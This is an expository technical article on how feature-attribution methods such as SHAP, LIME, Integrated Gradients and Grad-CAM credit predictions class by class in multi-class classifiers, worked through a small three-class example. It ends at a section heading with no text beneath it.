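# Feature attributions for each class of a classifier, and what they can and cannot show

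## What it means to credit a prediction to its inputs, class by class

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its share in that output. The features may be the columns of a medical record, the words of a sentence or the pixels of a photograph. The best-known tools are SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single input. Both are post-hoc methods, which explain a finished model's outputs without changing the model.

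People want feature attributions for practical reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives two examples. Clinicians need to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and US law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing a loan.

A loan model with two outcomes, grant or refuse, is the simple case. Many classifiers choose among more than two classes, and for those SHAP and LIME can return a separate set of attributions for each class. These are harder to interpret than they seem, partly because of how a classifier computes its probabilities.

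### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A classifier with K classes typically computes one logit per class, an unbounded score that may be negative. The softmax function then turns the K logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. In the notation of Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, with F_k for the logit of class k:

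P(k) = exp(F_k) / (exp(F_1) + … + exp(F_K))

Every logit appears in the denominator, so no class's probability depends on its own logit alone.

Take a classifier with two yes/no features, x1 and x2, and three classes, A, B and C. The logit of A is 3x1 + x2, the logit of B is x1 + 2x2, and the logit of C is 0 whatever the input. Only four inputs are possible:

| Input (x1, x2) | Logits of A, B, C | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
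|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| (1, 0) | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 2, 0 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| (1, 1) | 4, 3, 0 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |

For the input (1, 1), the classifier predicts A with probability 0.721. We want to know how much of that probability comes from x1 and how much from x2.

### Credit needs a comparison

Crediting a prediction to its inputs requires a baseline, which is the reference input, or set of inputs, against which a method measures each feature's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a baseline because people who blame a cause have its absence in mind as the alternative. For image classifiers, the paper uses an all-black image. Other common choices are the average of the data, a sample from the training set or a blurred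 copy of the image. In the three-class example, the baseline is (0, 0), where all three classes are equally likely.

A different baseline can give different attributions for the same model and the same input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with a model that multiplies its two inputs, so that its output at (1, 1) is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets 1 and the first gets 0, because only the second has changed. Both attributions are correct, but they explain changes from different starting points, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret a chart of attributions.

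Most methods also aim for completeness, which some authors call efficiency and which means that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) gives an example with FinBERT, a language model that rates financial text as positive, neutral or negative. The input is a sentence in which a company reports strong earnings for the quarter, and the baseline is a bland sentence about a financial statement for the year. The sentiment score is about 0.94 for the input and about −0.04 for the baseline, a difference of 0.98. The word "strong" gets 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02, which add up to 0.98.

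In the three-class example, the logit of A goes from 0 at the baseline to 4 at (1, 1). The logit is a weighted sum with no joint effect to divide, so x1 gets 3 and x2 gets 1. Completeness checks only the total, and 100 and −96 also add up to 4, so a method needs further rules to arrive at one split.

### One column per class

The same calculation for B and C fills in a table of features by classes:

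| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 0 |

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls a method class-dependent if its attributions for the same input can change when the user picks a different class. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps over images, are all class-dependent.

*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) describes the attributions for a whole data set as a three-dimensional block of samples by features by classes. One of its data sets has 39 features for each of 2,422 people, who are divided into three classes (normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease), so each person has 117 attributions. The usual chart for a single prediction, the waterfall plot, stacks one bar per feature from the average output to the actual one, and a bar cannot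 show three numbers at once. Lin and Fukuyama instead draw a path through a space with one dimension per class, then flatten it onto a page.

*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) describes two common shortcuts. Some pipelines show only the attributions for the predicted class, which discards the evidence for the other classes. Others merge the attributions across classes, which obscures the differences between classes.

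### Why two classes are easy and three are not

With two classes, the table reduces to a single column. The two probabilities sum to one, so one number is enough to describe the prediction, as Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues point out in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024). That number is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which equals the difference between the two logits.

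Without class C, the prediction depends only on the gap between the logits of A and B, which is 2x1 − x2. Splitting the gap evenly between the classes gives x1 a value of +1 for A and −1 for B, and gives x2 a value of −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, so each input's two values are equal and opposite. Zhang and colleagues show the same symmetry in a model of pneumonia deaths, where the curve for surviving is the exact reflection of the curve for dying. With two classes, the sign of an attribution is easy to interpret, because whatever raises the log-odds of dying also raises the probability of dying.

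With three classes that stops being true. In the table above, x2 has an attribution of +1 for A, but switching x2 on lowers the probability of A, from 0.333 to 0.245 when x1 is off and from 0.844 to 0.721 when x1 is on. This happens because x2 adds 1 to the logit of A but 2 to the logit of B, and the softmax raises the probability of the class whose logit gains most. More generally, Zhang and colleagues point out that a class's logit can rise while its probability falls, if the other logits rise faster. Class C's attributions are all zero, yet its probability drops from 0.333 to 0.013 when both inputs are on.

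None of these attributions is wrong about the logits, but the logits themselves are hard to explain unambiguously. According to *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026), adding the same amount to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, so the attribution map for a single class can shift arbitrarily.

Explaining the probabilities instead gives x2 a negative attribution for A, which matches what happened, but each probability depends on the whole list of classes. At (1, 1) the probability of A is 0.388 above its baseline value, and the attributions divide that amount between x1 and x2. If C is removed from the list, the amount shrinks to 0.231, although the formula for A's logit has not changed. The 2025 paper on correlation-aware attribution recommends logits or calibrated class scores for this reason. Noé and colleagues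 object to any method that handles the probabilities one class at a time, because what matters in a set of probabilities is their relative size.

So each choice of output has something against it, and which objection matters depends on what the reader wanted to know.

### Three questions a reader may have in mind

*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) sorts explanations by whether they answer "Why P?", "What if?" or "Why P, rather than Q?". In the three-class example, each question has a different answer.

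The column for A is enough to show what raised A's logit. Relative to the baseline, x1 contributed 3 and x2 contributed 1. The column does not show whether A's logit rose or fell relative to B's.

A contrastive attribution explains what favours one class over another, such as A over B. Chen and Guo compute it by subtracting B's column from A's, which is valid for SHAP-type scores because the score of a difference is the difference of the scores. The result is +2 for x1 and −1 for x2, so x2 counts against A when the rival is B. When the rival is C, x2 counts in favour of A, by +1. Because the attribution depends on the rival, someone has to choose one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) offers two options, comparing the winning class with its strongest competitor or with each of the other classes in turn. Either way, each comparison involves only two classes.

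FinBERT also has three classes, and the sentiment score in the earnings example is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". The score is therefore already a contrast between two classes, and it leaves out "neutral". A sentence scores zero if the model assigns all the probability to "neutral", but also if it splits the probability evenly between "positive" and "negative".

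*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which brings findings from the social sciences to the subject, argues that why-questions are contrastive. If that is right, a person who asks why the classifier chose A mostly wants to know why it did not choose something else, and a chart of the attributions for A alone does not answer that question.

To find out what the model would do if a feature changed, we can change the feature and run the model again, without using attributions. With x1 off, the model predicts B with a probability of 0.665. With x2 off, it still predicts A, with a higher probability than before, 0.844. Attributions would also show how the logits in this example change, because the logits are plain sums, but they fail for the model that multiplies its two inputs. In that model, each feature has an attribution of one half from the (0, 0) baseline, yet switching off either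 one lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The difference also affects which methods researchers compare. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) re-examined a contrastive method that had been compared with few competitors. The reviewers accepted the original authors' defence that the competing methods look for ways to move an input into another class, whereas theirs explains why the input landed in this class and not in others.

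A feature's effect on a classifier's output can differ from its effect in the world. Rerunning a medical classifier with a lower blood pressure shows how the classifier responds, but not what would happen if a drug lowered the patient's blood pressure, because the drug might alter other features too. Sarpong and Commey consider mistaking attributions for causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

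### Faithfulness and the deletion test

An attribution is worth having only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the model's behaviour or computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

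An explanation can help its users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would appear exactly when the model was right, but the highlights would not show which words the model had relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness cannot be achieved, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

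The most common measure of faithfulness is the deletion test, which removes the features with the highest attributions and measures how much the output changes. If the attributions are faithful, the output should drop sharply. A companion test keeps only those features and measures how much of the prediction remains.

In the three-class example, deleting a feature means setting it back to 0. The top feature for class A is x1, and it clearly passes the deletion test, since deleting it cuts the probability of A from 0.721 to 0.245. The +1 for x2 passes the test on the logit but fails it on the probability. Deleting x2 lowers the logit of A from 4 to 3, exactly the attributed amount, but raises the probability of A from 0.721 to 0.844.

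Shanklin and colleagues trace this kind of disagreement to the lack of a fixed interpretation for attributions. A reader can take them as forecasts of how the output will change, as a ranking of the features, or only as a way to pick out the few features that matter. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three published tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Calling an explanation faithful is therefore incomplete without stating which claim was tested and on which output.

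The deletion test also has a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2017. An image with pixels removed may look unnatural, and the output may drop only because the network was not trained on anything like it. Even the toy classifier can have this problem. If x1 and x2 always had the same value in its training data, that data would not include (1, 0) or (0, 1), the two inputs on which the deletion test depends.

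## How LIME, SHAP and gradient methods score inputs for each class

Jethani and colleagues divide attribution methods into two groups. Removal-based methods, such as LIME and SHAP, remove features and measure how the output changes. Gradient-based methods use the output's derivatives. Both kinds explain one number at a time, so the user has to choose a class and a scale for the output. The choice of scale can turn a positive score into a negative one.

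### LIME fits a small linear model to one class

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. To explain one class for one input, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels known as superpixels. Each part is either present (1) or absent (0).
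2. Make many altered copies of the input with random parts absent. In an image, an absent superpixel turns grey.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the chosen class.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user can set. Close copies count for more.
5. Choose a limited number of features, K, and fit a weighted linear model to the recorded probabilities. Its coefficients are the scores.

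Ribeiro and colleagues repeat the fit for each class, with that class's probability as the target. In one of their examples, Google's Inception network gives a picture probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". LIME selects different superpixels for each of these classes. Those for "electric guitar" include the fretboard, which suggests why the network misclassified an acoustic guitar as an electric one.

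The three-class example is small enough to do this by hand. Take the input (1, 1), use all four possible inputs as the samples, and choose σ so that the weight halves with each changed feature. The weights are then 1 for (1, 1), 1/2 for each of its neighbours and 1/4 for (0, 0). With these weights, the coefficient of x1 is two-thirds of its effect when x2 is on plus one-third of its effect when x2 is off. For class A those effects are 0.477 and 0.510 (calculated before rounding the probabilities), which gives 0.488. The full set of coefficients is:

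| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.488 | −0.340 | −0.148 |
| x2 | −0.111 | 0.211 | −0.100 |

LIME does not guarantee completeness. The scores for C add up to −0.249, although C's probability falls by 0.320 between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

For tabular data, the LIME package's documentation describes a slightly different procedure. The software sorts each numerical column into quartiles, and a feature counts as present when the sampled value falls into the same quartile as the original. By default, it draws samples around the average of the training data rather than around the person whose prediction it is explaining, so only the sample weights make the explanation local.

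### When LIME's scores cancel across classes

Each row of the table above adds up to zero, and this is not a coincidence. Suppose that LIME uses the same samples, weights and features for every class. Each coefficient is then a fixed weighted sum of the recorded probabilities, and only the probabilities differ from class to class. Write y_c for the probabilities recorded for class c, w_c for its coefficients and M for the matrix that turns one into the other. Adding over the classes gives

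Σ w_c = Σ M y_c = M (Σ y_c) = M · 1 = 0

The class probabilities sum to 1 for every sample, so adding each feature's coefficients across the classes gives the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the constant 1. The best fit to that constant has an intercept of 1 and a coefficient of zero for every feature.

The argument requires the linear model to have an intercept. The model in the 2016 paper has none, but the software adds one. The software also uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, but the argument still holds because each ridge coefficient is still a fixed weighted sum of the outputs.

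Separate feature selection does break the cancellation. Take the input (0, 1), for which the classifier predicts B, and let LIME keep only one feature per class. The complete fit would be:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.488 | −0.340 | −0.148 |
| x2 | −0.100 | 0.272 | −0.172 |

The charts for classes A and B keep x1, which has the larger coefficient for both, while the chart for C keeps x2. The visible scores for x1 are now 0.488 and −0.340, which add up to 0.148. x2 has its largest effect on B, but a reader comparing the three charts would conclude that x2 matters only for C and that x1 has no bearing on C.

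LIME's software selects features separately for each class. TensorWatch, a Microsoft debugging tool, contains a copy of LIME's fitting routine, `explain_instance_with_data()`. The routine takes the probability column for one class, chooses the features that best fit that column, and then fits a ridge regression to them. For tables, LIME keeps ten features by default, so explanations for different classes can use different features whenever a data set has more than ten columns. For images, the default limit is 100,000, far more than the usual number of superpixels, so the explanation for every class uses all of them.

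By default, the tabular version of LIME explains only the class with index 1, the second in the list, whichever class the model predicted. This can mislead users of multi-class models.

### Shapley values divide one output among the features

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory. Several players earn a sum together, and we want to divide it according to what each one contributed. Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. In the machine-learning version the players are features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With F for the set of all features, feature i gets

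φ_i = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in output from adding i, over all possible orderings of the features.

Two features can be added in two orders. If x1 is added first, it raises the probability of A from 0.333 to 0.844, a gain of 0.510. If it is added after x2, it raises the probability from 0.245 to 0.721, a gain of 0.477. The average gain is 0.494.

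Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave SHAP its name and its main theoretical argument. They consider every method that describes a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature, a family that includes LIME, and ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up to the model's output. This is completeness.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
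- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination, its score does not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three. Textbooks usually derive the same formula from completeness, symmetry (two interchangeable features get equal scores), the dummy property (a feature that never changes the output gets zero) and linearity (the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of their scores). Because the class probabilities always sum to 1, linearity means that a feature's Shapley values on the probabilities must sum to zero across the classes, as LIME's coefficients do when all classes share the same set of features.

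LIME and SHAP can give the same input scores of opposite sign. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is +1, the average of +5 (when it is added first) and −3 (when it is added second). LIME with the halving weights used above gives each symptom −1/3, because it gives more weight to cases near this patient, where adding either symptom to the other lowers the score from 5 to 2. With a kernel wide enough to weight all four cases equally, LIME also gives +1. The sign of a LIME score can therefore depend on the kernel width, and there is no standard way to choose that width.

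Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the sickness score between the symptoms, and the answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME's scores. This is evidence about how people divide credit, but it does not make LIME's answer wrong, since removing one symptom from this patient does raise the score.

The conditions of the uniqueness theorem all concern a single output, so the theorem does not establish that a score of 3 for class A and a score of 1 for class B are on a common scale. It also assumes v is already defined, so whoever computes the scores has to decide what the model's output is when a feature is absent.

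### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The Shapley formula covers every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each new feature. The 39 features in Lin and Fukuyama's Alzheimer's data have about 550 billion combinations, so in practice software has to use a shortcut.

KernelSHAP is a regression much like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. With M features, a combination in which s of them are present gets the weight

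(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. With four features, a combination of one or three features has a weight of 0.25 and a combination of two has 0.125. The empty and the full combination get infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the baseline output and the actual output exactly. LIME's weights, in contrast, keep falling with distance from the input, and this is why its scores need not add up.

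KernelSHAP saves time by sampling the combinations. According to its documentation, the current SHAP software takes 2,048 samples plus two for every feature, or 2,126 for the Alzheimer's data. A single run of the model returns the outputs for all classes, so the classes can share samples, but the software solves a separate regression for each output. Since version 0.47.0, it has kept only ten features by default, and these can differ between classes. The scores for one feature may then fail to cancel across classes, as also happens in LIME.

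TreeSHAP is exact and fast, but it works only for decision trees and collections of them. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests to a leaf, which holds the output. When a feature is absent, the input goes down both branches of any test on that feature, and the output is a weighted average of the leaves it reaches. Running the tree once for each combination of features would take far too long, so TreeSHAP sends all the combinations down the tree together. It keeps track of how much weight combinations of each size carry into each branch, which is enough because the Shapley weights depend only on how many features a combination contains. The running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth.

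Models such as XGBoost add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Shapley values are linear, so TreeSHAP can compute scores for each tree separately and add them. In a multi-class problem, XGBoost normally grows a separate group of trees for each class and sums their outputs to get that class's logit, so the scores for each class come from that class's trees.

Newer algorithms have improved on the original. The shapiq library now uses numerical integration, which stays exact for trees of any depth. The SHAP package offers a cruder option that uses only one order of the features. According to the package's documentation, this gives too much weight to the lower splits.

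### Two ways of removing a feature

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so software has to fill the gap with something. Sarpong and Commey give two main definitions of the output v(S), where x_S stands for the known features:

- Interventional (or marginal) removal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′) ]. The missing values X′ come from a reference data set, without regard to the known features.
- Conditional removal: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. The missing values come only from cases that match the known features.

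If a patient is known to be two metres tall but their weight is missing, interventional removal may pair that height with a child's weight, whereas conditional removal uses the weights of people who are two metres tall. The two methods give the same Shapley values when the features are independent, and generally different values otherwise.

In the three-class example, suppose half the training data is (0, 0) and the other half is (1, 1). The average logit of A is then 2, so the scores for A at (1, 1) add up to 2. Interventional removal gives x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of 0.5, in proportion to their 3:1 weights in the formula. Conditional removal gives each a score of 1, because knowing either feature reveals the other. For class B, interventional removal gives 0.5 to x1 and 1 to x2, while conditional removal gives 0.75 to both. The conditional scores therefore don't show that the classifier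 uses the two features differently.

Interventional removal has the same weakness as the deletion test, because it runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in this data. Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but it requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, and it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. A developer debugging a model would probably prefer interventional scores, which follow the formula. Conditional scores suit questions about what information the features carry in the data better.

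In the paper that introduced KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional removal, but assumed independent features to make the calculation practical. KernelSHAP therefore normally computes interventional scores rather than conditional ones.

In the current SHAP software, the meaning of a tree model's scores can depend on whether the user passes reference data as an argument. If the user does, the software uses interventional removal, for which the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 reference rows. Otherwise, it follows the tree and weights each branch by the number of training cases that went down it, which takes some of the dependence between features into account.

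### The same prediction on two scales

From here on, the three-class example again uses the baseline (0, 0), the simplest kind of interventional removal. The Shapley values for the logits match the scores in the earlier table because each logit is a weighted sum of the features. Lundberg and Lee show that in such models, a feature's score is its weight times its difference from the reference value. For the probabilities, the effect of one feature depends on the other, so the averaging affects the scores.

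| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, logits | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| x2, logits | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| x1, probabilities | 0.494 | −0.310 | −0.184 | 0 |
| x2, probabilities | −0.106 | 0.242 | −0.136 | 0 |

(The rounding of the third decimal keeps the rows and columns adding up.)

Only two of the six scores, x1 for A and x2 for B, have the same sign on both scales. The score of x1 for B goes from +1 to −0.310. Switching on x1 raises B's logit, but it raises A's by three times as much, so B loses probability. The score of x2 for A goes from +1 to −0.106, and both of C's zeros become negative, which matches the drops in probability described earlier.

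The rankings change too. On the logits, x2 ranks first for B, with a score of 2 against 1 for x1. On the probabilities, x1 ranks first in absolute size, with −0.310 against 0.242 for x2, and its score changes from positive to negative.

The probability and logit scores are both exact Shapley values with the same baseline, so both are complete. The probability scores account for competition between classes, so a negative score means that, on average, adding the feature made the class less likely. The logit scores describe each class's formula separately. They are simpler but not unique, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the scores without changing the probabilities.

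Sarpong and Commey define attribution for multi-class models on the logit, while Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME on the probability.

A third scale, which can look like the first, is the log-odds of A against all other classes, log(P(A) / (1 − P(A))). On this scale, x1 scores 2.229 and x2 scores −0.585, compared with 3 and 1 on A's logit. These scores have the same signs as the probability scores because the log-odds of a class rises exactly when its probability does.

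### Gradient methods

Neural networks allow another approach, because software can calculate the derivative of any output with respect to every input. The plain gradient for class c is ∂F_c/∂x_i, the rate at which F_c, the network's output for that class, changes as feature i changes slightly.

In the three-class example, the gradient of A's logit is (3, 1) everywhere. The gradient of a softmax probability also involves the other classes:

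∂P(c)/∂x_i = P(c) × ( w_ic − Σ_k P(k) w_ik )

where w_ik is the weight of feature i in the logit of class k. A feature raises the probability of a class only if its weight for that class exceeds its average weight over all classes, with the probabilities as weights. At (1, 1) the average weight of x2 is 1.25, more than its weight of 1 for A, so the gradient of P(A) with respect to x2 is −0.182.

A gradient describes only very small changes, and it can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even if the feature was decisive in getting there. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses this by moving in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averaging the gradient along the way:

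IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness. For A's logit, it gives 3 and 1, the same as the Shapley values. For A's probability, it gives about 0.52 and −0.13, while the Shapley values are 0.494 and −0.106. Both pairs add up to 0.388. The values differ because Integrated Gradients switches on both features together, while the Shapley calculation switches them on one at a time.

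Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output of the chosen class, ignores the other outputs, and works backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole amount has reached the inputs. For the three-class example, this would divide A's logit of 4 into 3 and 1. DeepLIFT is similar but distributes the difference between the output and its value at a reference input. Lundberg and Lee treat layer-wise relevance propagation as DeepLIFT with all the reference activations set to zero. Both methods use the same rules for every class and change only the output they start from.

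Grad-CAM builds its heat maps from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. This layer contains many activation maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern appears. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, write the heat map for class c as

L_c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k )

where A_k is an activation map, α_k is its coefficient and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In Grad-CAM, α_k is the average gradient of the class's output over the map. The activation maps are the same for every class, so two heat maps for one image are different mixtures of the same ingredients. Because of the ReLU, evidence against a class disappears from its heat map, and the maps for different classes cannot cancel as LIME and SHAP scores on probabilities can.

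Jung and Oh treat the activation maps as the features and use the maps' approximate Shapley values as the coefficients. They explain the logit, but their faithfulness tests measure how much the softmax probability changes when they remove parts of the image. An area that raises the logits of two similar classes equally could get a high score and still have little effect on the probability of either.

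### What the software explains by default

Users often do not choose between logits and probabilities at all, because the software does it for them. The defaults are:

| Software | Model | Output explained by default |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, tree explainer | XGBoost, LightGBM | Log-odds with two classes, logits with more |
| SHAP, tree explainer | scikit-learn random forest | Probabilities |
| SHAP, kernel explainer | Any function | Whatever the function returns |
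| SHAP, linear explainer | Linear models, including logistic regression | The weighted sum, which is a log-odds or a logit |
| LIME | Any classifier | Probabilities |

With default settings, scores for a random forest are in units of probability, while scores for an XGBoost model trained on the same data are in logits. A score of 0.3 is large in probability but modest in logits. In a three-class problem, even the signs of the two models' scores may not be comparable.

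The documentation of the SHAP tree explainer warns that the scores may not add up to the model's probabilities. For an XGBoost classifier, it advises adding the scores to the expected value and applying the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. This works for two classes but not for three. In the three-class example, the scores for A add up to a logit of 4, which the logistic function converts to 0.982, while the actual probability is 0.721. Getting the actual probability requires applying the softmax to the totals for all three classes. The tree explainer can also explain probabilities directly, but only with interventional removal.

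The shape of the results also varies with the model and the version of SHAP, which causes further trouble. With two classes, the tree explainer returns one column of scores for XGBoost and two for a scikit-learn random forest. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record that version 0.45.0, from March 2024, replaced the list of tables returned for models with several outputs, one per class, with a single three-dimensional array. Older code that uses the index [1] to select the scores for the second class will, on the new array, select the second person in the data set, with scores for every class.

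The kernel explainer leaves more choices to the user. If the user gives it a function that returns probabilities, it explains probabilities, and an optional "logit" setting converts them to log-odds. With three or more classes, these are the log-odds of one class against all the others, not the class's logit.

Seldon's *Kernel SHAP explanation for multinomial logistic regression models*, a tutorial from a machine-learning software company, confuses log-odds with logits. It trains a classifier on three kinds of wine and states that the log-odds of each class against the rest is a weighted sum of the features. That holds for two classes, but with a three-class softmax only the logits are weighted sums. The tutorial then runs KernelSHAP with the logit setting and checks the results against scores calculated from the model's coefficients. For x2 and class A in our example, the same check would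 compare −0.585 with +1. In the wine data the two rankings mostly agree, with two features swapped. The tutorial treats the comparison as a test of KernelSHAP's accuracy, but some of the disagreement may come from the difference in scale.

The tutorial also assumes that a positive coefficient raises the probability of a class, and estimates the size of the effect as w × P × (1 − P). For x2 and class A at (1, 1), this formula gives +0.201, but the true gradient is −0.182.

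Specialists also mix output scales. Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP, LIME and two versions of DeepLIFT on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They used each method's scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3, then measured the change in log-odds. SHAP and LIME explained the network's final output, after the softmax, while both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the layer before it. The methods that came closer to Shapley values did better, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the output it explained.

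## Mathematical results on comparing scores between classes

A softmax classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between its logits. Any amount shared by all the logits cancels out of the predictions but remains in the attribution scores for every class.

### Adding the same function to every logit

If we add a quantity g to the logit of every class, the new probability of class k is

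exp(F_k + g) / Σ_j exp(F_j + g) = [exp(g) × exp(F_k)] / [exp(g) × Σ_j exp(F_j)]

= exp(F_k) / Σ_j exp(F_j) = P(k)

This is called shift invariance. The quantity g must be the same for every class, but it can be any function g(x) of the input.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function g(x) to all the logits changes the gradient of each one from ∇F_k to ∇F_k + ∇g. The predictions, the training loss and its gradient stay the same. Since g can be any function, the gradient of a single logit can be made to look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore call individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own".

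Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have the same problem because both are linear. The score of F_k + g is the score of F_k plus the score of g, so adding g to every class's output adds the same numbers to every class's column.

In the three-class example, let g be −2x1. The logits become x1 + x2 for A, −x1 + 2x2 for B and −2x1 for C. At (1, 1) they are 2, 1 and −2 instead of 4, 3 and 0, and the probabilities are still 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013. The other three inputs also keep their probabilities. The scores, again with the baseline (0, 0), are:

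| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, original logits | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, shifted logits | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| x2, both versions | 1 | 2 | 0 |

According to the original scores, x1 supports A and B and has nothing to do with C, but according to the shifted scores, it supports A and counts against B and C. Both versions satisfy completeness, so completeness cannot determine which is right. For example, A's scores add up to its logit in each version, which is 4 in the original and 2 in the shifted one.

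The shift also affects comparisons between features. For class A, x1 scores three times as much as x2 on the original logits, but their scores are equal on the shifted logits. Subtracting 3x1 instead would give x1 a score of zero for A. Because the shift can be different for each feature, it preserves the gaps between classes along a row of the table but can change the gaps between features down a column. The usual SHAP chart for a single class shows one column. For an XGBoost model with three or more classes, where the software explains logits by default, the model's predictions therefore do not determine the order of the bars.

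Adding the same heat map to the heat maps of all classes doesn't change the predictions, whatever values the added map has at each location. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* proves this for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose map for each class adds up to that class's logit. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows how a change in the weights produces such an added map. Raising the weight of one activation map by the same amount for every class brightens every heat map wherever that activation map is strong. Lowering the weight far enough makes it negative, and if the method then replaces negative values with zero, that region disappears from the heat maps.

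Removing negative values also changes the gaps between classes, which shifting the logits preserves. The original scores for x1 are 3 for A and 1 for B, a gap of 2. On the shifted logits they are 1 and −1, still a gap of 2, but a chart that shows only positive evidence would give 1 and 0, a gap of 1.

### Six models with the same predictions

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with additive models, in which each class's logit is a sum of curves, one per feature. People normally interpret such a model by looking at its curves, without any post-hoc method. Zhang and colleagues drew six toy models with one feature and three classes:

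- In one model all three curves rise, and in another all three fall.
- In a third, the curves for A and B rise while the curve for C falls.
- In a fourth, two curves fall at first while the other rises, and then all three rise.
- The last two have a large drop in the middle and a repeated oscillation.

All six models make identical predictions. As the feature increases, the probability of A always rises and the probabilities of B and C always fall. Someone who looked at the model with two rising curves would probably conclude, wrongly, that the feature makes B more likely.

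For each feature i, adding the same function g_i to the curves of all classes gives an equivalent model, whatever function g_i is. A model with 85 features, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained on infant deaths, has 85 of these free functions. This ambiguity is present in the model's own curves, which are exact, so it would remain even if SHAP and LIME made no approximations.

### The order of the classes is safe

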